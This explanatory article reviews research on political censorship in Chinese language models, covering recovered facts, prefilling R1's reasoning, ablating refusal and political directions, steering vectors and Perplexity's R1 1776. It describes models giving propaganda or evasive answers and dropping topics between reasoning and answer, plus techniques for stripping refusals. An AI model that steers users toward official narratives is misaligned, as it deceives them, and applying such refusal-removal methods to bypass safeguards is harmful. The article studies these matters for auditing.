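The choice of questions is more of a limitation. The initial scoring gave a refusal 50 points and a falsehood close to 0, so picking the lowest scores favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over questions it always refused. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that the model sometimes answered with a lie and sometimes with the truth. The model had already revealed some knowledge on these questions, so the results can't show how much it knows about suppressed topics in general. They expect removing the refusals would largely solve the problem for questions that a model always refuses, but they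 did not test this. But the selection can't account for the results on R1 or MiniMax, because it used only Qwen3-32B's answers.

All the questions also concern famous events. The instructions to GPT-5.2 specified the most widely recognised aspects of each topic, which large numbers of web pages describe in many languages. A model may have learned about the Tiananmen massacre but nothing about a strike in a provincial town.

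### Recognising a false answer

A model that lacked the facts should also struggle to tell a false account from a true one. Casademunt and colleagues showed the two Qwen3 models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether those answers were correct. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers, so a model can't score well by calling everything false. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 percent on the same answers.

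The researchers describe this as close to the best an uncensored model could do. That is fair for the larger Qwen model but overstates the result for the smaller one, which scored 83.2 percent against GPT-4.1 mini's 96.3. The smaller model caught almost all the false answers but also rejected 29 percent of the true ones. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed.

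Scores fell when the researchers instead asked, in a follow-up message, whether the model's last answer had contained anything inaccurate. The larger model scored 75.3 percent. The smaller model scored 34.4 percent, well below chance, because it reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. The developer's policy may affect how a model describes its own answers more than how it judges text written by others.

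The good results have a rival explanation. Official statements have a recognisable style, and a model might mark one as unreliable because of that style, without knowing anything about the event. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, using unrelated material, and it picked out false answers with 71 and 83 percent balanced accuracy, though style could partly explain this result too.

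*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 facts on eight sensitive topics and compares the probability that a model assigns to a true sentence with the probabilities it assigns to false ones, so it relies less on what the model writes. In one example, a model with 8 billion parameters assigned a much higher probability to the statement that the Chinese government had deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989 than to the false alternatives, which included a "patriotic celebration that ended peacefully".

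But when the true sentence was that China censors discussion of the massacre, the same model strongly favoured a false alternative. The model may know one of these facts and not the other. A low probability for a true sentence, like a false answer, could result from post-training or from what the model read in pretraining.

### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can often read it. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) examined R1's chain of thought within days of the model's release. Asked about the Tiananmen protests, R1 answered that it was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and offered to talk about mathematics. The researchers then supplied the first few words of its reasoning. R1 continued that students and workers had called for free speech and an end to corruption, that martial law was declared, and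 that there were a large number of casualties. These details are accurate, although supplying a model's opening words can lead it to invent things.

Naseh and colleagues applied the same idea to all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. R1 had given its censored answers without any reasoning. When the researchers got it to reason first, it fully answered almost 98 percent of the prompts.

R1's full answers could still be wrong. The researchers had no list of facts to check them against, so they compared them with answers from R1-1776, a version that Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original R1 more accurate in 58 and 62.5 percent of cases. In one example, the retrained version wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, and R1 did not. These results make it unlikely that R1 was merely guessing,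 but they don't show how many of its answers were right.

Two other results from the same study suggest that R1 has the facts. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training and probably shares much of its knowledge, censored only about 13 percent of the prompts. R1 itself censored 99.6 percent of the prompts in Chinese translation but only 61 percent in Farsi. Missing knowledge wouldn't explain this difference, unless R1 made up the additional answers it gave in Farsi.

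Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its answers. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own online service to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics. The topics came from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles that Chinese censors have deleted. The service blocked 12 topics with an error message or a blank reply. On another 72, about 11 percent, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with any of 20 neutral topics, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics. R1 most often dropped topics about the legal system, politics and history, many of which involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

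This clearly shows that R1 can start on a topic and then drop it. It is weaker evidence that R1 knows the suppressed facts, because the keywords came from the prompt. A model that only repeated the question in its reasoning would have passed the test.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the expected answer. R1's real answers lacked words such as "transparency", "data" and "fact" more often than V3's did. But V3 is a different model with its own policy, and it was given that reasoning instead of a question. The word most often missing from R1's answers was the Chinese for "review" or "comment", and "dimension" and "core" were also often missing. The absence of these words looks more like a difference in writing style than a sign of censorship.

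Naseh and colleagues found that R1 gave censored answers without reasoning first, while Qiu and colleagues found that it reasoned about the topic and then gave an evasive answer. The findings probably differ because Naseh and colleagues identified censored answers partly by their missing reasoning, so they would have missed many of the evasions that Qiu and colleagues counted. Either way, reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find what it leaves out.

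A model can also contain information about the policy itself. Rager and Bau got R1 to list subjects that it should avoid. The list began with Tiananmen, which their question had been about, but it also included Falun Gong, Taiwanese independence and Uyghur separatists, which they had not mentioned. In Chinese, the list was more general, covering kinds of misconduct by the government or the Party. Rager and Bau warn that they don't fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour, and a model could make one up.

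Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, dealt with this problem by testing each topic the model listed. Their program asks the model to name topics it won't discuss, has it write six requests about each new topic, and checks whether the model refuses them. Topics it refuses become starting points for the next round. The program can therefore find censored subjects that no researcher thought to ask about, whereas Casademunt and colleagues began with topics already known to be sensitive. But because the program looks for refusals, it might miss a subject on which the model gives an approved account.

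### When there is nothing to recover

All these methods would fail on a model that had never learned the facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models for *Deep Ignorance*, to see whether a developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open-weight model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A milder version passed some of these documents to a classifier, which decided which ones to restore.

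The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, in which they rated each possible answer without seeing the others. They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by post-training.

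Training on unrelated encyclopedia text is a better test of whether knowledge is suppressed or absent. It did not restore knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the post-training protections because those models still had the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they trained a Qwen3 model on ordinary chat data. The two studies are only roughly comparable because they used different models and tests, but the Qwen3 model behaved like one with suppressed knowledge.

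The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Supplying documents should therefore also make up for facts omitted for political reasons, unless a separate policy stopped the model from using them.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents containing false biology to the training text, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but found no convincing benefit. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted newspaper articles did change Llama 2's answers about Chinese politics, so false text can work in some circumstances. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their documents did not form a coherent false account, which a propaganda department can provide.

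Nobody appears to have published a comparable filtering experiment on a political subject. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. According to the paper, keyword filters could remove particular facts or historical events, and classifiers could remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. It does not measure how well either method would work.

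The nearest evidence concerns word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a set of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Yang and Roberts studied embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia that many Chinese readers use because the government blocks Wikipedia. According to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), these embeddings showed weaker associations with democracy, freedom and historical events. So censored text weakens what a system learns about these subjects, but a large language model trained on text from the whole web wouldn't necessarily lose the facts altogether.

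Political filtering would probably miss more than biological filtering, because biology has a distinctive technical vocabulary, whereas people refer to the Tiananmen massacre by its date, by euphemisms, and in passing in articles about other things. Removing every document that mentions Taiwan or Xi Jinping would also discard a lot of useful news and history.

Some evidence suggests that at least one Chinese developer relied on post-training instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later version's internal activations on harmless prompts. The two versions then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on topics sensitive in China. Llama 2 showed no such difference under the same procedure. A gap in the pretraining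 text would have affected both versions of Qwen, so post-training must have added something specific to these topics. The comparison does not show how much information about them either version contains.

The recovered facts therefore settle the question only for well-known events and the models that researchers have tested. In Pan and Xu's study, a Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. The correct facts about him may or may not have been in the model. Finding out would require questioning it with techniques like those that worked on R1.

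## How a model links a sensitive topic to an approved answer, and what happens when the link is cut

If a model contains the facts about an event and still denies it, something in the model must connect the question to the approved answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, divides the process into three stages. The model *detects* that a question concerns a sensitive topic, *routes* it to a kind of answer (a refusal, an official account or a plain statement of the facts) and *generates* the words. Frank argues that post-training mostly changes the routing and leaves the knowledge intact. If so, cutting the link between the topic and the approved answer should lead the model to state the facts.

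The study is a preprint by a single author, Greg Frank of the company MACE AI. It covers nine open-weight models from five developers. The largest has 9.4 billion parameters (trained numbers), far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. Nobody has observed the three stages directly. Frank infers routing when a change inside a model alters its answer but not its ability to recognise the topic, and acknowledges that a model organised differently could give the same results.

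### Detecting the topic

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier for detecting one piece of information in a model's activations. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, these activations form lists of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to sort a question into one of two groups. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on questions they have already sorted.

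Frank trained probes on 48 questions. Half concerned Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Covid or the Party leadership, and the other half were similar questions on subjects unconnected with the Party. The probes sorted all 48 correctly in all nine models. This does not prove that the models have a detector for Chinese politics, because probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology also got everything right. In Qwen3-8B, so did probes trained on the political questions with randomly shuffled labels.

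A score of 100 percent is meaningless here, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any grouping of 48 questions. Similarly, if three dots on paper don't lie in a row, a straight line can separate the black dots from the white ones however they are coloured. With four dots, a line can't separate every colouring, but each extra dimension allows one more dot, so 48 dots are well within the limit for 4,096 dimensions.

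Frank trained probes on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth, so that memorising questions about Tiananmen, for example, would not help a probe classify questions about Tibet. At the best-performing point in each of eight models, average accuracy was between 93.8 and 100 percent. In a related test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level.

The test was small, though. The topic sizes that Frank lists add up to 24 questions instead of 48, and some topics had only a few. Choosing the best point afterwards also raised the scores of two models, which averaged 79 and 83 percent across a range fixed in advance.

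It is also unclear what the probes detected. In the examples from a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a question about Tiananmen in 1989 is paired with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. If none of the comparison questions are about China, a probe can pass the test by detecting China instead of political sensitivity. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99 percent, although Microsoft has no evident reason to train a model to recognise subjects Beijing censors. Comparing the sensitive topics with harmless Chinese ones, such as cookery or railway timetables, would show which of the two the probes detect. Frank did find that the same keyword scored differently in differently framed questions, so the models respond to more than the keyword, but that check used only 17 prompts.

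### Routing it to an answer

Detecting a sensitive topic can't alone determine a model's answer, because models that detect it about equally well respond very differently. Frank collected 128 Chinese-language answers from four models, and human reviewers sorted them into categories that could overlap.

| Model and developer | Probe accuracy on a held-out topic | Most common kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
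| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 99.0% | Propaganda, 94% |
| R1-Distill-7B (DeepSeek) | 93.8% | Propaganda, 78% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 94.8% | Accurate, 88% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 99.0% | Evasive, 59% |

GLM-4-9B is Chinese, like the two models above it, and the probes did about as well on it, but none of its answers counted as propaganda. Something other than detection must explain the difference. It could be routing in Frank's sense, or the models could have learned different accounts of the events from different training text.

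The language of a question can change whether a model answers it. GLM-Z1, also from Zhipu, answered all 32 English questions, so it clearly had answers to give, but it refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, including some on Tiananmen. However, the refusal rate of Microsoft's Phi rose by the same amount, so a change of language can produce refusals without any Chinese policy.

Tests with images provide separate evidence that recognising a subject triggers the official account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that accept images, seven of them Chinese. They made degraded versions of 14 famous images, down to a bare silhouette. Some models still gave the official framing for the silhouettes of political icons. The framing depended more on whether a model recognised the subject than on how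 much detail it could see. Yang and colleagues did not look for the mechanism inside the models.

In some reasoning models, the routing is visible in the output. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied three models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models left their reasoning blank on 60 to 75 percent of 1,455 prompts that other researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable, compared with at most 3 percent of harmless prompts and about 5 percent of harmful ones. Cyberey and Evans call the blank reasoning *thought suppression*.

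When the models refused a political prompt, they almost always left their reasoning blank. In a further 33 to 44 percent of cases, they skipped the reasoning but still answered, often with the government's line. They rarely skipped it on harmful prompts, so they seem to have learned a way of handling politics that differs from ordinary safety training.

Cyberey and Evans also describe a *refusal-compliance vector*, a direction in a model's activations that runs from complying with a request to refusing it. The further the activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse, and pushing them either way changes that likelihood. A similar vector exists for thought suppression. As the researchers pushed the 7-billion-parameter model away from suppression, its answer about Taiwan's independence changed from the One-China principle, to a discussion of the complexities, to a statement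 that Taiwan is an independent nation. Since the last answer is no more neutral than the first, a hard enough push can evidently go beyond removing the policy's effect and move a model to the opposite position.

### The arithmetic of cutting the link

Frank tried to cut the link by *ablation*, which removes a direction from the activations to see what changes in the output. The political direction is the difference between a model's average activations on the sensitive questions and its average on the comparison questions. The formula for removing it is:

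h' = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction (scaled to a length of 1) and h' is the result. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. To calculate it, we multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the products. The number α sets how much of the part of h that lies along v to subtract.

Suppose a model had only two activations, h = (3, 4), and the political direction was v = (1, 0). Then h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. With α = 1, the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves h' = (0, 4), which has no component in the political direction.

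The ablation's effect on a fact depends on how the model stores it. If a later part of the model reads the fact along the direction (0, 1), the value is 4 both before and after the ablation. If it instead reads the fact along (0.6, 0.8), which leans partly towards the political direction, the value falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The ablation has unintentionally weakened the fact, which is a simple example of entanglement. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that the more a model's features overlap, the harder it is to change one without affecting others.

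Only α = 1 removes the component exactly. With α = 3, the result is (3 − 9, 4) = (−6, 4), so the political component is twice as large as before and points the other way. The overlapping fact now has a value of −0.4. A real model may never have produced such activations in training, and its later parts may output nonsense for that reason alone.

### Four models after the cut

Frank ablated the political direction in the DeepSeek, GLM-4 and Phi models from the table above and in Qwen3-8B. According to the abstract, this "eliminates censorship and produces accurate factual output" in most of them. No answer from the first three named the wrong event. The detailed results are more modest. As a control, Frank instead removed a *safety direction*, the difference between the activations on harmful and harmless requests. For each condition, human coders classified 32 answers to political questions,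 pooled across the models.

| Kind of answer | No change | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Confabulated (made up) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9 to 53.1 percent, which is two more answers out of 32 and could easily be chance. Removing the political direction raised the number of accurate or partly factual answers from 20 to 24, but removing the safety direction raised it to 25. So these results don't show that the political direction in particular was holding back the facts.

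There was not much censorship to remove either. Only 6 of the 32 unaltered answers were evasive, and one of the three models came from Microsoft. Frank also reports that removing the political direction ended all refusals in five models, whereas removing a sentiment, formality or arbitrary direction changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. This is better evidence of a specific effect, but some of the models rarely refused even before the removal. The DeepSeek model had declined 2 of 48 prompts, and the Phi model had declined 3.

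All the coded answers were about politics, so they can't show whether the models got worse at mathematics or programming. They support the narrow conclusion that someone can disturb the political direction in these three models without making their political answers obviously worse.

Qwen3-8B did much worse. After ablation, it substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the critics. The table shows how the coders classified its answers.

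| Kind of answer from Qwen3-8B | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal or evasion | 1% | 58% |
| Accurate or partly factual | 1% | 13% |

Frank writes that 72 percent of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but the first two rows add up to 59 percent. The higher figure fits if it also includes the generic filler. Either way, almost none of the answers were right.

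### Entanglement or damage?

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with its policy on them, so that removing one removes the other. If that is correct, ablation can't recover the facts from this model. But Frank describes the direction as "projected out", which is true only when the ablation strength α is 1, and all the values listed for Qwen3-8B are well above that. In the follow-up, which applies the same formula to smaller components, Frank concedes that a strength other than 1 does not give an exact projection. The answers in the table also come from a range of strengths, and Frank observed that the model became less coherent at the highest, so some of the errors may come from damage to the model.

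The errors suggest what went wrong. The political direction points from the comparison questions towards the Chinese ones, so reversing it pushes the model towards the comparison questions. If those were about famous events in other countries, the model might well name Pearl Harbor or Waterloo. On this reading, the ablation in effect made the model treat the question as being about somewhere other than China, so the errors don't show that policy and knowledge are linked.

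Frank's best reply is that removing the safety direction from the same model produced no answers describing the wrong event. This suggests that disruption alone is not enough to make Qwen3-8B confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The two ablations garbled similar shares of the answers, 19 and 15 percent, so they may have been about equally disruptive.

The comparison has two weaknesses, though. After the removal of the safety direction, the model still refused or evaded 58 percent of the time, and a refusal can't name the wrong event. Only about ten of the 48 answers gave any account of the subject, and three of those had the wrong date. The formula also moves the activations in proportion to h·v. Political questions are bound to extend a long way along the political direction and need not extend far along the safety one, so the same α could cause a much larger disturbance in the first case.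 (The 58 percent is puzzling in itself, because Frank writes elsewhere in the paper that removing the safety direction ended Qwen3-8B's political censorship.)

Frank's follow-up gives a stronger reason for doubt. Frank subtracted a fixed amount of the political direction from Qwen3-8B, instead of a multiple of the amount present. After a strong subtraction, AI judges classified the model's answers to selected political questions as direct and factual. Frank treats these labels as exploratory. If they are even roughly right, the model can still get the facts right when its political direction is suppressed, and the wrong events in the first study came from the way Frank removed the direction.

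In one of the first paper's tests on Qwen3-8B, half of the Tiananmen prompts had also helped to choose the strength of the ablation, which could have exaggerated its success. As a second check, Frank repeated the test with separate prompts and reports that the ablation ended the refusals. But the unaltered model had not refused any of the new prompts, so this check is not evidence that the ablation stops refusals.

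Other researchers have treated damage as an ordinary risk of the method. Casademunt and colleagues tested censored models with a direction removed, using versions that had received some light further training "to repair any damage". Nobody has yet compared the intervention at α = 1 on Qwen3-8B with a control that moves the activations equally far, with human coders judging the answers from both. Until someone does, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers are weak evidence of entanglement.

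### One direction or many?

Frank measured the angle between the political and safety directions to see whether political policy and ordinary safety training share a mechanism. The usual measure is the *cosine*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was close to 0 almost everywhere in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini, the DeepSeek model and Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

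GLM-4 was the exception, but a cosine of this kind depends on the researcher's prompts as well as the model. GLM-4's cosine reached 0.93 at one point, which would mean that its political and safety directions were nearly the same. When Frank used a broader set of political questions to define the political direction, the cosine at that point fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The choice of safety prompts had a similar effect on Yi's cosine, which was 0.83 with eight pairs of prompts and at most 0.06 with 120 pairs.

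Right angles are also weaker evidence of separation than they sound. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is expected unless the model has tied the two together in a simple way. Activity along one direction can also depend on activity along the other even when the two are perpendicular. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this and concludes that the angle is not evidence for or against statistical dependence. For example, "across" and "up" are at right angles, but a point at the far right of a circle can't also be at the top.

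Frank regards Yi as a clear example of detection without routing, because probes can find political topics in the model but it hardly ever refuses to discuss them. However, Frank reports only refusals as a measure of policy in Yi, and these would not reveal any narrative steering.

There may not be a single political direction to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction taken from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals of such questions from about 100 percent to none. Removing one taken from all eight topics in a larger set cut refusals only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. In the follow-up, AI judges counted just nine refusals by Qwen3-8B on 120 questions about 15 topics, and those nine included all eight Tiananmen questions. This suggests that the model's refusals may have been largely the result of a rule about one event rather than a general political policy.

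Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reached a similar result with a different method. Their program finds patterns in the activations of two models and reserves part of its capacity for patterns that only one of them has. It was not set up to look for politics, but when it compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1, it found a pattern in Qwen for alignment with the Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening that pattern switched the censorship on or off. The program also found several narrower pro-China patterns, so the policy was not confined to one pattern.

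The same comparison found a pattern for "American exceptionalism" in Llama. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. Evidently the pattern can make Llama produce such claims even though the model's ordinary answers don't depend much on it. The finding also doesn't show whether the pattern came from Meta's policy or from American training text.

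An experiment on Western models shows the risk of removing too much. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) erased the whole concept of politics from the way some models represent a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on politically sensitive prompts fell from 63 to 15 percent, but LlamaGuard 3, a model that checks text for safety, stopped working entirely. The refusal rate leaves out nonsensical answers, so the 15 percent doesn't show how often Llama's answers made sense when it didn't refuse.

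The failure of political directions to transfer between models is very weak evidence for Frank's claim that each developer's training builds its own routing. Qwen3-8B's political direction had a cosine of 0.004 with that of GLM-4-9B, and removing it from GLM only reduced refusals from 5 to 4 out of 48. But two models trained separately have no reason to use their 4,096 numbers in the same order, so this could happen even if their routing were similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken first learned a translation between Llama and Qwen, and a flattery direction from Llama then made Qwen flatter its users. A fair test of political directions would need such a translation.

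### Where the routing sits

In the follow-up, Frank looked for the parts of a model that turn detection into refusal, concentrating on *attention heads*, which carry information from one word of a text to another. For ten candidates among the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, Frank swapped each head's activity on a sensitive question with its activity on the matching ordinary question and measured how far this moved the model towards the other kind of answer.

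One attention head responded to the sensitive word in a political question and to the punctuation in an ordinary one. Frank calls it a *gate* because it seems to start a process that later heads, the *amplifiers*, strengthen. Disabling the gate weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank examined. In a small check, disabling it reduced the later signal by an average of 10.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for disabling random nearby heads.

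But the gate does not control censorship by itself. Swapping its activity closed only about 1 percent of the gap between the sensitive and the ordinary case. Other components that don't move information between words contributed about 23 percent of the measured push towards refusal on varied questions, and about 61 percent on questions about a single topic. Frank warns that these internal measurements can change without changing the answer a user sees.

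The policy appears to start in an identifiable place and then spread through much of the model, so disabling the starting point may do little to cut the link. Cutting it may be even harder in large models. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and in every pair the most influential single head had less effect in the larger model.

Directions remain useful in larger models, at least for adding a policy. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used one to make an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse political questions. They report that the choice of training examples can determine whether a model refuses, changes the subject or leaves information out. A developer could therefore introduce narrative steering while a model is running, without retraining it.

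### From refusing to steering

Researchers have mostly looked for censorship by counting refusals, but Frank argues that this now misses most of it. As evidence, Frank compares three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 provocative or accusatory questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer that was not a refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Steering score |
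|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The two newest models never refused outright, but they got the maximum score for propaganda. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have passed them, even though they gave the official line every time. On comparable questions about Western history, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University, all the models scored about 1 for propaganda.

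The evidence for a change over time is weaker. Refusals rose before they fell, and the oldest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was already steering heavily, since human reviewers had labelled 94 percent of its Chinese answers as propaganda. In the follow-up, which used 24 questions, refusals went from 4 percent to 33 percent to none, while the steering score rose from 2.62 to 5. The rise in steering is clearer there, but the follow-up is by the same author, also uses a small set of questions, and relies on automated scores.

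Yang and colleagues found independent support in a much larger test, which collected 21,708 answers from models that accept images. Across four generations of Qwen, explicit refusals fell while answers that advanced the government's narrative became more common. Two AI judges scored every answer, and they agreed with the majority of three human experts 89.2 percent of the time on a sample of 200. The newer models were also larger, and the latest had a different internal design, so the shift may not be due only to Alibaba's policy.

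The AI judges are a weak point in all this work. Gemini classified 43 of 96 answers from Frank's ablation experiments as evasive, but the human coder agreed on only 14 of them. The coder judged most of the other 29 to be partly factual, accurate or just vague. The human and the AI judges agreed much better on whether an answer was made up. If Gemini mistakes incomplete answers for evasion, it may also give too many answers high steering scores. Frank never checked the Qwen3.5 models' perfect scores against human ratings. Of the three AI judges that Yadav and colleagues compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority least often.

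Even refusals can be hard to count. In one set of 120 answers from Qwen3-8B, an automatic check found 9 refusals, while two human raters found 22 and 44. In Yang and colleagues' study, Chinese models gave the official framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge. Comparisons between models may therefore be reliable even when the judge is poor, but the exact percentages often aren't.

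Small sets of questions can also give unreliable results. In a wider screen of 46 models, Frank measured how much more often each model censored questions about China than matching questions about the West. With eight questions of each kind, the gap was 88 percentage points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 75 for a version of DeepSeek-V3. With 32 of each, the gaps were 9 and −3. The gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 to 74.

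With eight questions, each answer moves the result by 12.5 points. Frank attributes the changes to noise, but noise may not fully explain them. If Kimi K2 censored seven of the first eight Chinese questions, and those eight were among the 32, the gap should have stayed above 20 points unless the model also censored some of the Western questions. The questions, the scoring or the servers running the models may have differed between the two rounds.

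In the larger round, 38 models gave usable results. Only four had a gap of more than 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Another 29 had a gap within 10 points. Frank suggests that Nova may have picked up its pattern from its training data. The screen is a good reason not to trust small samples, including the 16 questions used to compare Qwen generations.

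The decline in refusals also makes a policy harder to find inside a model. Cyberey and Evans used refusal phrases and blank reasoning to locate their vectors, but a model that reasons normally and then gives the official account shows neither. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method doesn't need these signs, but a pattern it finds for a pro-China narrative could be either a policy of endorsing Beijing's position or only knowledge of that position. A model needs that knowledge to answer questions about China well, so anyone who removes the pattern has to check that the model can still explain what Beijing claims.

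## Removing the policy by retraining or distillation

Cutting a political direction out of a model requires finding it first. Retraining and distillation avoid that search. To retrain the model, a company continues its post-training on new questions and answers until the model stops giving the approved answers. In distillation, the company trains a different model on the censored model's outputs and hopes to copy the skills without the policy.

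### What Perplexity put into R1 1776

The best-known retrained model is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025 and named after the year of American independence. Perplexity describes it as free of Chinese Communist Party censorship and as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Anyone can download the weights, and Perplexity also offered the model through its paid service.

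Human experts first listed about 300 subjects on which R1 gave censored answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity then built a program to detect censorship in several languages and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered it. Because R1 reasons before it answers, each prompt needed a chain of thought as well as a new answer. Perplexity called this one of the hardest parts, and it hasn't disclosed exactly where the answers and reasoning came from.

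The policy had affected more than answers about history. In an example from eWeek, R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, and it restated China's claim to the island without making a financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Sherwood News quotes much simpler examples from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas: "What is China's form of government?" and "Who is Xi Jinping?"

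Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, with human annotators and AI judges looking for evasive or sanitised answers. It also compared the model with R1 on standard benchmarks. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists four: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), DROP (reading comprehension, often with arithmetic), MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME (a mathematics competition for school students). Perplexity reported that R1 1776 performed "on par" with R1 and concluded that the retraining had not affected its core reasoning. However, Perplexity was evaluating its own product and had a clear interest in that result.

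The refusals largely went away. Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's service to give R1 1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it gave no refusals or stock answers. Its accuracy is less certain. When the researchers got the original R1 to answer fully, AI judges preferred R1's answers for accuracy more often than R1 1776's. The judges only chose the more accurate answer in each of 600 pairs, so R1 1776 could have lost most comparisons and still been right nearly every time.

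Naseh and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a reference, which they assumed was relatively unbiased about China. An AI judge rated the original R1's answer closer to the reference than R1 1776's about 70 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased, but an answer can also differ from one American model's because of its style, its length or its greater accuracy.

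R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and credited him with co-writing Charter 08, which he had only signed. Both errors exaggerate his importance to the democracy movement. A single example can't establish a pattern, but this is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that has learned to write admiringly about dissidents without learning more facts about each one.

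### How the old refusals came back

Perplexity also made a 70-billion-parameter version from one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* tested it at full precision, with each weight stored in 16 bits, and again with each weight stored in 8 bits. The full-precision form refused none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The 8-bit form refused ten groups of them, including human rights, the Chinese political system and Covid. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit form left its reasoning blank and gave the same kind of stock apology as R1.

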